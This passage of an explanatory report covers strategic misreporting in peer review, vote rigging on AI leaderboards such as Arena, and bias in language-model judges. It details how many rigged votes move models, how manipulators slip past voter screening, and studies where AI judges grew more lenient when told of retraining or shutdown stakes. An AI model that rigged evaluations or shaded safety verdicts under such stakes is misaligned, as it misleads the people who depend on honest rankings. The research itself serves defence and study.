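Even an honest ranking can help its author. D finishes fourth when its author is honest, but its average position over all six orders is 4.33, a difference of −0.33. Shuffling the authors shows how large such accidental benefits tend to be. Honest reviewers would have submitted the same rankings whichever entry was theirs, so their real total should be similar to the shuffled totals. Strategic reviewers choose rankings to suit their own entries, so shuffling should remove much of the benefit.

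This reasoning requires that entries be assigned to reviewers at random. If an organiser gives people entries similar to their own, a link between a reviewer's ranking and their own entry may come from the assignment rather than manipulation. The test also assumes that a reviewer's honest errors and tastes are unrelated to the entry they submitted. A designer who makes minimalist web pages and sincerely prefers them would violate that assumption, as would a language model that favours its own style. When both assumptions hold, the chance of a false alarm is at most the chosen limit, whatever the counting rule. In simulations, the false-alarm rate also stayed within the limit when reviewers with stronger entries judged more accurately, although the proof doesn't cover that case.

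#### How often does the test detect manipulation?

The researchers applied the test to groups of 20 drawn repeatedly from their 55 subjects, nearly all of whom were manipulating. One version used only the subjects' rankings. The other also used an impartial ranking of the same entries, which an organiser might get from a teacher or an outside expert. It measures how much each reviewer's ranking would have helped if everyone else had been honest.

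| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected with impartial rankings | 61% | 57% | 87% | 100% | 9% |
| Detected without them | 17% | 2% | 16% | 1% | 8% |

With impartial rankings, the test worked well in the first four rounds. The researchers attribute the 9% in round 5 to an unlucky assignment of players to reviewers, because the test did better when they simulated the same mix of strategies with many other assignments. Without impartial rankings, the test sometimes detected manipulation less often than a test that raised the alarm at random 5% of the time.

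The test can detect only manipulation that succeeds. A reviewer who dishonestly ranks the wrong rival low gains nothing, so the manipulation does not show up in the total. When most reviewers lie, a strategy that would work against honest opponents may fail against the actual ones, and then only the version of the test with impartial rankings can detect it. An organiser can still run the version without impartial rankings on existing records and pool the results of several contests.

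The test adds up small effects across all reviewers, so it can't identify which ones lied. The researchers consider this an advantage because nobody faces a personal accusation. Leaderboard operators, however, need to find individual voters who behave unusually, and they may not know about those voters' connections to a model.

### Impartial rules

An organiser can instead remove the motive to misreport by using an impartial counting rule. Kahng, Kotturi and colleagues (2018), in *Ranking Wily People Who Rank Each Other*, call a rule impartial if no rater's report can change the probability that their own entry finishes in any particular place.

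Impartial rules don't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because the theorem applies when raters can have any preferences about the result. Raters who care only about their own place can't gain by lying under an impartial rule, because their reports don't affect that place.

When entries are sorted by score, a rater can move their own entry up by lowering another entry's score, even if they can't affect their own entry's score. Ignoring what raters report about their own entries is therefore not enough to prevent strategic misreporting.

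The simplest solution is to split the entrants at random into two groups that judge only each other's members. One group's entries take the odd places in the final table and the other's take the even places. Suppose six entries, A to F from best to worst, fall into these groups:

- **Group 1:** A, D and E. The authors of B, C and F rank these entries, which take first, third and fifth place.
- **Group 2:** B, C and F. The authors of A, D and E rank these entries, which take second, fourth and sixth place.

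If everyone is honest, the final order is A, B, D, C, E, F. The rater who wrote B would like to beat A and may rank A last, but this can only rearrange A, D and E among the odd places. B stays second because its place depends on the raters who wrote A, D and E. They can't gain by lying about B either, since their own entries can't take an even place.

#### What impartiality costs

The split already put one pair in the wrong order, since D finished above C. Other splits can misplace entries further, even when everyone is honest. If A, B and C form one group and take the odd places, the result is A, D, B, E, C, F, so D, the fourth-best entry, comes second and C falls from third to fifth. If D's group takes the odd places instead, D finishes ahead of A.

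More elaborate rules can reduce such errors but can't eliminate them. Kahng and colleagues proved that no impartial rule can always place every entrant near their Borda position. Their argument works with just three entrants who rank everyone, including themselves. First, second and third place earn 2, 1 and 0 points. A's author submits C, A, B and C's author submits B, C, A. If B's author submits B, A, C, B wins with 4 points. If B's author submits A, C, B, B comes last with 2. Under an impartial rule, the ballot from B's author can't affect B's place, so B must have the same chance of coming first in both cases. The rule is therefore likely to be far from the Borda result in at least one of them.

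*HirePeer*, by Kotturi, Kahng and colleagues, measured how accurately people rank others' work when their own is also being ranked. Experienced workers on Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk wrote advice for newcomers and then compared pairs of texts by other participants. The ten best texts out of 50 earned bonuses of up to $10. The researchers told one group that their comparisons could not affect their own place, and did not tell another group this. They then compared the resulting rankings with the judgements of 50 workers who had no text in the contest. A score of 100% means that the ranking agrees with the majority of these outside workers on every pair they judged.

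| Counting rule | Impartial? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny (the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons) | No | 96.6% |
| Two groups, as in the example | Yes | 88.8% |
| Committee (a random committee ranks the rest, and its members judge one another for reserved places) | Yes | 80.4% |
| Several groups, with a lottery based on their rankings | Yes | 78.3% |

The two-group rule was the most accurate of the impartial rules, even though Kahng and colleagues had developed the other two because it can do very badly in the worst case. The researchers estimate that in a contest with 20 candidates, a loss of 6.7% is equivalent to swapping two pairs of adjacent candidates, and a loss of 10% to swapping three.

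Much of the loss comes from discarded comparisons. The participants compared random pairs before the split into groups, and the two-group rule could use a comparison only if both texts came from the group the rater wasn't in, so it discarded 75% of them on average. An organiser can avoid this by forming the groups first and showing raters only pairs from the other group.

The ordinary Kemeny rule was highly accurate even though every rater had a motive to lie, so the impartial rules reduced accuracy more than manipulation did here. That may not be true of other contests. The researchers acknowledge that people may find it harder to see how to cheat when comparing two texts than when ranking a whole list. One false ranking also matters more in a small panel than among 50 raters.

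Finding qualified raters is also harder, because the best judge of an entry may be in the same group as its author. Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning*, developed ways to form the groups while losing as little expertise as possible. Grouping is more complicated when reviewers have several papers and papers have several authors, a case that *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (2018) addresses. A company that enters three models in a contest would likewise need to have all three models and all its staff in the same group.

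#### Telling raters that lying can't help

Impartial rules don't discourage lying if raters don't know about them. In another experiment, Kotturi and colleagues asked 170 Mechanical Turk workers to correct the typos in a product review and then rank it against others. Every participant edited the same review, whose true place was sixth out of eight. Participants earned a bonus if the review finished in the top five of the combined ranking, with $5 for first place.

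Participants who heard nothing about an impartial rule ranked their own review at 4.2 on average. Those who learned that their ranking could not affect their own review's place ranked it at about 5.5. A message that began "To prevent you from cheating" made almost no difference.

Nobody told these participants to manipulate their rankings, so the experiment helps answer the question that the students' game left open. Some of the exaggeration could have been sincere, because people may like a text better after working on it. But the message about consequences made the rankings more accurate without changing the reviews, which suggests that part of the exaggeration was strategic. Because participants ranked their own review alongside the others, the experiment measured only self-promotion and does not show how many people would deliberately rank a rival's review too low.

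The same message may also make raters careless. In the contest with advice texts, participants who knew about the impartial rule believed less strongly that their effort affected their place, with a median answer of 2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4 in the other set. The researchers suspect that these participants judged less carefully, which would account for part of the lost accuracy. The underlying problem, according to Olckers and Walsh, is that a rater who cares only about winning has no reason either to lie or to be honest under an impartial rule.

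Impartial rules also do not prevent favouritism. A rater can still help a friend in the other group, and two friends can agree to promote each other.

### The National Science Foundation's trial

In 2013, the US National Science Foundation tried having applicants to its Sensors and Sensing Systems programme rank a random selection of one another's grant proposals. *Optimal Impartial Selection* (2013) explains that an applicant's chance of success depended partly on how well their reviews agreed with other reviews of the same proposals.

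Applicants have a reason not to rank a strong rival unfairly low when a ranking far from everyone else's counts against them. But this rule can also penalise honest disagreement. An applicant who admires an unusual proposal but expects others to dislike it has a reason to rank it low. Merrifield and Saari, who proposed a similar scheme for allocating telescope time in 2009, worried that it could lead to "conservative mediocrity", according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026).

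The NSF's scheme was not impartial, because the reviews an applicant wrote affected their own chances of funding. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (2016) cites criticism of funders' schemes for this reason. The criticism is about incentives and doesn't establish that any applicant misreported.

The trial prompted other researchers to design an impartial alternative called Credible Subset. It lists the applicants who would win, plus everyone who could have won by changing their own reviews, and picks the winners from that list at random. An applicant might still try to shorten the list to improve their odds. To remove that incentive, the rule sometimes selects nobody, which a funder may find hard to accept.

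Dollar Partition splits applicants into several groups and uses grades from outside each group to decide how many grants the group gets, so a group with many strong proposals can receive more. *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* describes tests in which Dollar Partition consistently outperformed Credible Subset.

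## Vote rigging on public leaderboards

To use an impartial rule, an organiser must know which entry each rater has a stake in. Organisers of public leaderboards rarely can. Anyone can vote on Arena, and a developer's employee looks like any other visitor.

Each visitor compares only two answers, but the votes together rank many models, so the impossibility theorem still applies. A vote between two models can change the rank of a third.

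### How a vote between two models moves a third

Suppose voters compare models A, B and C, with 100 honest votes on each pair:

| Comparison | Votes |
|---|---|
| A against B | 48 to 52 |
| A against C | 60 to 40 |
| B against C | 60 to 40 |

Model B leads with 112 wins, ahead of A with 108 and C with 80. A supporter of A then adds seven false votes for C over B, which moves A into first place without changing A's own record.

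This happens because fitted Bradley–Terry scores must reproduce each model's total wins. B still has 112 wins, but now from 207 comparisons instead of 200. If A and B had equal scores, the formula would predict 112.03 wins for B and 107.97 for A. B has slightly fewer wins than predicted and A has slightly more, so A must have the higher score.

The supporter could have done the same with five votes for A over B, but would have needed 11 for A over C. The formula already predicts that A will beat C, so another win there changes little, while a win for C over B is an upset and changes the ratings more. A vote between two other models can therefore help the supporter's favourite more than a vote for the favourite itself.

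### How many votes it takes

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). They added simulated votes, recalculated the scores and recorded how far a target model rose. The target models started at around 92nd place on average.

One type of manipulator voted for the target model whenever it appeared, and in other comparisons abstained, declared a tie, chose at random or voted as ordinary users do. The other type rigged every comparison, casting whichever vote most improved the target's score relative to the model ranked one place above it.

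| Comparisons added | Places gained by rigging only the target's comparisons | Places gained by rigging every comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 to 1 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 1 to 3 | 6 |
| 20,000 | 2 to 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 12 to 13 | 21 to 22 |

With 20,000 added comparisons, the first approach raised the target model by about four places on average and the second by about ten. If a site picks pairs at random from 129 models, any one model appears in only about 1.6% of them, or roughly 310 of the 20,000. Rigging only comparisons that didn't include the target still raised it by five or six places.

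The manipulation worked about as well with only the published scores as with the full voting records. Even 100,000 honest votes arriving at the same time reduced the manipulator's gain by only about one place.

All these figures are for a manipulator that knew which models it was comparing. In a smaller simulation with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, the manipulator had to infer the models' names. Rigging every comparison gained five places on average when the manipulator had the voting records and three when it had only the published scores.

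#### Moving a model near the top

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many votes a manipulator would have to cast to make particular moves on the leaderboard, and how many comparisons it would have to go through to cast them. These estimates also drew on about 1.7 million votes. The manipulator abstained unless it thought the target model was present, and it judged this correctly 95% of the time.

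| Move | Votes cast | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Last place (129th) up to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| 5th up to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd up to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th up to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 1st down to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |

Min and colleagues report tens of thousands of votes, compared with hundreds in this study, because they counted every comparison as a vote, including those in which the manipulator abstained. Measured in comparisons, the two studies agree quite well. Raising the last-placed model by four places took 24,000 comparisons in this study, and 20,000 raised the targets in Min and colleagues' study by about four.

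Leading models are usually harder to move because they already have more votes. The fifth-placed model had 47,703 votes and the last-placed one had 2,443. The ten-place gains from the middle of the table are therefore weak evidence of what the same effort would achieve near the top. However, a developer in second place may not need to raise its own model, because pushing the leader down took fewer votes.

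#### Smaller and more crowded leaderboards

The newest simulation, in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models and added as many as 10,000 more. Manipulators who calculated the best vote each time raised models by up to 20 places. Others followed a much simpler rule, voting for the target model when it was present and otherwise for the weaker model. They raised models by up to 15 places but lifted 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the calculated votes.

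Models just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to move. Such clusters may be getting more common at the top. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) found that the leading models are increasingly crowded together.

The number of rigged votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the total number of votes on the leaderboard. In this dataset, raising a model two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes. Arena's text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so the same rise there might take around 100,000. Its code and search leaderboards have only about as many votes as the simulation used, so they are much easier to rig.

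First place can depend on far fewer votes than these figures suggest. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the top-ranked model. In one dataset, that was two votes out of 57,477, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. But a manipulator can't delete other people's votes, let alone choose the most influential ones, so the result shows how close the leading models were but doesn't measure how hard the leaderboard would be to rig.

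### How well the defences work

#### Hiding the models' names

According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models' names are hidden count towards the rankings. This prevents casual favouritism, but several research groups have shown that a determined manipulator can often infer the names.

Hiding model names in only some comparisons still limits vote rigging. When Min and colleagues hid the names in half of the comparisons, the gain from rigging every comparison fell from about ten places to between four and six. Manipulators who rigged only the comparisons that included the target model gained at most three places.

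#### Making each vote more expensive

Huang and colleagues estimated that rigging a site with no defences would cost only about $440, nearly all of it for preparation. If the site limits votes per account, an attacker must also pay to open more accounts. With a limit of 100 comparisons, for example, moving a model from second place to first would take 450 accounts. Requiring users to log in with an email address or phone number makes each account more expensive, but may also change who votes and what they ask.

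A site could also reject or give less weight to prompts that people have used before. The researchers estimate this would add about $2.20 per comparison to an attacker's costs, or roughly $99,000 for the same move. It works less well against developers promoting their own models, who have the strongest motive, because they can recognise those models' answers more easily than outsiders can.

Rigging every comparison weakens all of these measures, since the manipulator needs fewer comparisons to gain the same number of places.

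#### Screening voters

Checks on leaderboard voters aim to identify individual accounts, unlike the test for strategic peer reviewers. The simplest check is for repetition. Min and colleagues simulated a site that ignored a user's next 200 votes after 100 identical choices in a row. This removed about 80% of the gain for a manipulator who abstained whenever the target model was absent. A manipulator can avoid the check by choosing at random instead of abstaining.

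A second check compares each user's votes with the votes expected from the leaderboard's scores. It caught manipulators who chose at random between models they didn't care about, but missed those who followed the public ranking in such cases, because their votes looked normal. Manipulators who otherwise rigged every comparison could also hide by casting some ordinary votes. When ordinary votes made up about 20% of their total, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the manipulators lost less than 15% of their gain.

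Huang and colleagues tested publishing slightly inaccurate scores to catch voters who copy the public ranking. Honest voters judge the answers themselves, so their votes still match the true scores, while the copiers' votes match the false ones. Making the scores less accurate catches more copiers, but it also puts more models in the wrong place on the public leaderboard.

Some manipulation would pass any check for false votes because every vote is honest. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, simulated users raised one model from 33rd place to 18th by always writing prompts in Hungarian, which the model handled unusually well, and voting for the better answer. This isn't strategic misreporting, but it distorts the ranking just as much. The paper suggests grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight.

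#### Filtering out improbable votes

A site can screen individual votes instead of voters, which also works against people with many accounts. Min and colleagues discarded new votes for any model that the existing scores gave little chance of winning. The cutoff was a 10% chance in the loosest filter and 30% in the strictest. Rigging every comparison still raised a model six or seven places under the strictest filter, compared with nine or ten under the loosest.

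Such a filter also discards honest votes. If one model beats another 75% of the time, the strictest filter removes every win by the weaker model, so the stronger one appears to win all the new comparisons. A score that started too low by chance would also be harder to correct.

#### Publishing how much rigging a result can withstand

The rank spread Arena shows beside each rank accounts for chance but not for rigged votes. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, found that a few hundred rigged votes can make standard confidence intervals support a false ranking. They propose reporting how many rigged votes each claim that one model beats another can withstand.

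Their method works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on A in every vote between A and B. In one version, each win multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 and each loss halves it. If A is no better than B, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, so reaching 20 is good evidence that A is better. One forged vote can multiply the money by at most 1.5, so allowing for ten forged votes raises the threshold to 20 × 1.5¹⁰, or about 1,150 units. The full method combines 14 gamblers who bet different amounts, because smaller bets work better when two models are close.

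A claim that model A beats model B depends only on votes between those two models, so rigging other comparisons can't affect it. The number of forged votes the claim can withstand grows almost as fast as A's lead over B. If A wins 55% of the time, every 100 new votes raise that number by about ten.

With 1.8 million Arena votes, claims about clearly separated models could withstand about 2,000 forged votes. But when the method covered all pairs at once, it couldn't confirm that the May 2024 version of GPT-4o was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A leaderboard that ranked only the pairs it could confirm would leave many neighbouring models unranked, and the order of those models is what a manipulator can most easily change.

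#### Changing the counting rule

*Leaderboard Hacking* also tested a version of Bradley–Terry that gives more weight to wins by highly ranked models. The researchers tried it against the tactic of adding copies of other models to the leaderboard, but not against false votes. The largest gain fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

### What Arena has changed

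Huang and colleagues warned the site in August 2024, and Min and colleagues did so in September. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and a system for detecting malicious users. By the time Huang and colleagues published their results in 2025, it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well these defences work in 2026. In its 2024 policy, LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, said it would make its method for identifying anomalous users public. Arena's April 2026 policy covers its ranking code, data releases and choice of model pairs, but doesn't explain how it screens voters. Secrecy is defensible, because the simulations show that manipulators who know how a check works can often avoid it. The site's FAQ invites users to vote as often as they like.

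Some recent changes may make rigging harder, although Arena made them for other reasons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary chats it had turned into comparisons. The extra votes increase the number a manipulator would need. Arena also found that these voters favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with, and it corrected the scores for both biases. Correcting these fixed biases doesn't remove deliberate rigging.

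Arena launched its agent leaderboard in June. To rig it, a manipulator would have to stage whole working sessions instead of clicking on an answer. No published simulation has tested how hard that would be.

The rewards for successful rigging have since grown. A funding round in October 2026 valued Arena at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena says it has tens of millions of visitors a month.

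### Has anyone rigged the live site?

The simulations did not change the real rankings, and no public evidence confirms that anyone else has changed them by rigging votes. Arena said in a statement printed in Huang and colleagues' paper that it was not aware of any attempts. Its changelog lists no removal of rigged votes between late April and late October 2026. In July, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, without giving a reason or mentioning manipulation.

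An anonymous forum user claimed to have rigged the rankings to win bets on which model would come first. The site's operators replied that their filters stop rigged votes, and neither side published enough evidence to settle the matter.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that rigging is rare, because the most effective simulated manipulators were also hard to detect, and only Arena has the account records needed to look for real ones. The simulations can't show that rigging is common either, because they only show what a given number of false votes would do if they got past the site's defences, and nobody outside Arena knows how many would.

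There is much better evidence that developers have gained an advantage without any false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that one company had tested 27 private versions of a model before releasing one that ranked second. Picking the version with the best score favours lucky results as well as good models. Arena replied that the advantage is only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and disappears as new votes come in.

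In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had customised to appeal to voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. The site also changed its policy and released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for the public to inspect.

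## How automated raters behave when they rank

Strategic misreporting is much easier to test for in automated raters than in people. The test is whether a report changes with the stakes, the counting rule or the other reports. Researchers can show a language model the same outputs twice, change one sentence of its prompt, and compare the two reports, whereas a leaderboard can't ask an anonymous visitor to vote again with different stakes. Much of the research on automated raters, however, has been about whether they favour their own outputs.

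### Do models rank their own answers too high?

A model that ranks its own answer first may be biased, or its answer may be the best. The usual measure compares the scores a model gives its own answers with the scores it gives other models' answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Surface* that this measure confuses bias with quality, because better answers deserve higher scores. They propose using "gold judgments" as a proxy for an answer's true quality.

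Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used other models as the standard of comparison instead. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 medical questions that American physicians had submitted to an online service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst, with the answers shown in random order and without model names.

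The researchers compared the place each model gave its own answer with the average place the other seven models gave it. If a model ranks its answer second and the others rank it fourth on average, the bias is +2. All eight models favoured their own answers, with an average bias of +1.22 places. The average places in the table are inferred from the published win rates and biases.

| Model | Average place in its own rankings | Average place in the others' rankings | Bias |
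|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

The two Qwen models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did. A simple count of wins would have made them look unbiased, because they still usually ranked those answers below most of the others.

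The sizes of the biases are hard to compare because a model with weaker answers has much more room to overrate them. The other models already ranked Claude Opus 5 second on average, so its bias of 0.97 is close to the maximum possible, which is about 1.

The five scoring criteria in the prompt didn't cause the bias. When the researchers removed them for 100 of the questions, the average bias was still +1.26. In another test, each of the eight models played the physician in 200 scenarios with a simulated patient, and all eight then ranked the eight conversations from each scenario. The bias was smaller, between +0.53 and +0.62 depending on how much of the conversation the raters saw.

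#### Why a high self-ranking may be deserved

Comparing how several raters judge the same answer helps avoid mistaking a model's high ranking of its own good answer for bias. But the method treats the other seven models' judgments as the standard, and those may be wrong. The study's physician review was still incomplete, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.6 Sol overrated its own answers or correctly credited them with merits that the other models missed.

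Honest differences in standards would produce the same pattern. A model whose standard for a good medical answer includes listing side effects will tend to write such answers and also rank them highly, whichever model wrote them. Models from the same company may share standards. When Ansari and colleagues compared companies instead of single models, raters placed their own company's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than raters from other companies did. But that average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't establish that models favour answers from their company's other model.

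A rater's uncertainty can also look like self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) identifies a flaw in earlier tests and estimates that correcting it could reduce measurement error by 89.6%. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that raters have trouble assessing answers to hard questions, which makes them seem to prefer their own answers more than they do.

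### Does hiding the author help?

Chae and colleagues designed a task in which a model couldn't recognise its own writing. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a shared list of 200. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. The list supplied all the wording, so the selections had no personal style.

Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher scores on average. But some models made better selections, which nearly every rater scored highly, and some raters were more generous than others. After the researchers adjusted for both and left out two raters that gave almost everything one of two adjacent scores, the models' remaining preference for their own selections was 0.003 points.

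In a second experiment, the prompt described each selection either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", and half of these labels were false. Raters scored selections labelled as their own 0.43 points higher than those labelled as another model's, while the true author made no measurable difference. All ten raters showed this pattern. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six of them both raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another model's.

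Labeling a research proposal as the rater's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered its feasibility score by about 0.1.

By contrast, when Ansari and colleagues showed raters the name of the model behind each answer, the average bias on the same 200 questions fell slightly, from +1.24 to +1.15. Perhaps a model doesn't always connect a product name in its prompt with itself, whereas "your own" is unambiguous. The tasks also differed, since Ansari's raters compared eight answers at once and Chae's scored one selection at a time.

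An organiser should avoid telling a rater which outputs are its own, for example when a model grades and revises its drafts. But removing names does little about a preference that exists without them. Disguising the writing may help somewhat more. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference in pairwise comparisons, but the preference came back when they tried to remove differences in style more completely. They suggest that models can recognise and favour their own outputs by meaning as well as wording.

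### Does the order of the answers matter?

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) had GPT-5.2 rank five models' answers to each of 3,000 questions. It ranked each set five times, with the answers shown in a new random order each time, which gave 15,000 rankings. An answer in the most favoured position ranked first 22.4% of the time, and one in the least favoured position 17.9%. With no order effect, the figure would be 20% for every position. The correlation between an answer's position in the prompt and its final rank was only 0.047.

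Over thousands of rankings, shuffling gives every model about the same share of good and bad positions, but it doesn't remove the effect of position from any one ranking. A system that uses a single ranking to choose which of five answers to show a user is therefore still exposed to that effect. It could instead rank the answers several times in different orders and combine the results.

With only two answers, a researcher can try both orders. Han and Kim (2026) did this in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* with five models and 4,000 pairs of answers from Arena. The two verdicts agreed for 78.5% to 89.4% of the pairs, depending on the model. Han and Kim counted conflicting verdicts as ties, which prevents order from deciding the winner but discards some information.

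Length had a larger effect than order in the medical study. Among answers to the same question, doubling the length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher, after controlling for each answer's author and position. The raters weren't necessarily wrong, since longer answers may contain more useful detail. In GPT-5.2's rankings, the longer of two answers ranked higher only 53.7% of the time.

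### Why a fixed bias is not yet strategy

Self-preference counts as strategic only if it changes with the rater's incentives. Ansari and colleagues did not vary how the rankings were used, so we can't tell from their results whether any model would have ranked differently if the stakes had been higher or lower.

A rater that ranked strategically to help its own answer win would also have a reason to bury the strongest rival. The medical rankings show little sign of this. The published figures imply that the other seven models ranked Claude Opus 5 first about 65% of the time, even though their own answers were also being ranked. Hidden names may have made rivals harder to identify, but a model can bury the best competing answer without knowing which model wrote it.

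Automated raters don't always favour their own company's models. Han and Kim compared each model's verdicts with those of human voters. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured their own companies' models more than the voters did, but Claude Haiku 4.5 judged Anthropic's models more harshly. GPT-6 Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's models and had no clear preference for OpenAI's. Differences in taste explain these results more easily than company loyalty does.

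### Do verdicts change with the stakes?

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, came closer to testing for strategy by keeping the outputs the same and changing the stated consequences. They collected 1,520 responses, which included safe answers, refusals, borderline answers and overtly harmful ones. Three models, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-R1-32B and DeepSeek-V3, judged each response safe or unsafe under four versions of the prompt, for a total of 18,240 judgments:

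- **Baseline:** The prompt mentioned no consequences.
- **Retraining:** Models with consistently low scores would undergo retraining.
- **Shutdown:** Models with consistently low safety scores would be permanently withdrawn.
- **Wider release:** Models with consistently high safety scores would go to millions of users.

The borderline answers produced the largest changes. One accurately described dangerous chemical mixtures but left out the safety warnings. The table gives the share of borderline answers that each model labeled unsafe on two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard.

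| Rater and benchmark | Baseline | Retraining | Shutdown | Wider release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, HarmBench | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, WildGuard | 41.3% | 41.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, WildGuard | 34.9% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 37.2% |
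| DeepSeek-V3, WildGuard | 43.3% | 40.7% | 40.0% | 39.3% |

The fall from 33.1% to 23.3% is the largest effect on the two safety benchmarks and amounts to about 15 of 150 answers. On WildGuard, the same model became slightly stricter under the same framing.

Typical changes were much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the rater and the framing. Averaging their detailed results for all four types of response on both benchmarks gives smaller falls of 0.3 to 2.6 points. The models tended towards leniency, but not reliably. Across the 72 comparisons with the baseline in those detailed results, the share of responses called unsafe fell in 46, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16.

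#### Was the leniency calculated?

The pattern doesn't fit a deliberate plan very well. The researchers expected raters to call more answers unsafe under the wider-release framing, because a mistake could then affect millions of people, but on average the raters called fewer unsafe.

In the detailed results, the average fall was 2.2 points under the retraining framing, 1.3 under the shutdown framing and 1.2 under the wider-release framing. A rater that simply wanted the other model to succeed would be lenient under all three framings, but it should react most strongly to the threat of a permanent shutdown, which is worse than retraining.

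Gupta and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made models generally agreeable whenever an evaluation seems important. A simpler possible explanation is that any extra text would have shifted the verdicts. The baseline prompt was one short sentence, while the other prompts each added a paragraph headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT". The experiment did not test a paragraph of similar length about something irrelevant.

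The researchers also checked whether DeepSeek-R1-32B, the only one of the three that writes out its reasoning, mentioned the consequences. They searched its reasoning in 4,560 judgments for terms related to retraining, shutdown, release or high stakes, and found none. They conclude that reading a model's reasoning would not reveal this bias.

That result needs checking. The search list included common words such as "consequence" and "production", which would normally appear now and then in thousands of passages about dangerous requests, so finding no matches may mean that the search failed. Even if it worked, a keyword search can miss paraphrases, and the lack of written planning doesn't prove that there was no influence.

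The experiment doesn't show whether raters rank strategically. The raters judged each response separately, so they couldn't help one model by ranking another lower. The prompts also didn't suggest that the retraining or shutdown would happen to the raters themselves. All three raters are older models with public weights. A closer test would have a current model rank several answers, including its own, and change only whether the lowest-ranked model faces replacement. The control prompt would need a paragraph of the same length that mentions no consequences.

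### Can models cast strategic ballots?

A model might be willing to vote strategically and still fail to work out which ballot would help. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for measuring whether models can work this out. It contains 600 elections, each with five voters and three, four or five options. One voter is a language model. The prompt gives it a preference ranking, the other four ballots, the counting rule and the tie-breaking order, and the model then submits its ballot.

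The elections use plurality, Borda, approval, instant runoff (Hare) or Copeland, which ranks options by the number of pairwise contests they win. There are at most 120 possible rankings, or 32 possible approval ballots, so a program can try every one. It records which ballots would give the model a better winner than an honest ballot would, and which would give it the best winner possible. The researchers therefore don't need to interpret the model's explanation or guess its intentions.

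A model can gain by submitting a false ballot in exactly half of the benchmark's elections. The other half test restraint, because no false ballot helps there. The benchmark therefore separates lies that succeed from lies that fail where a different one would have worked, and from lies that had no chance of success.

The researchers calculated three baselines:

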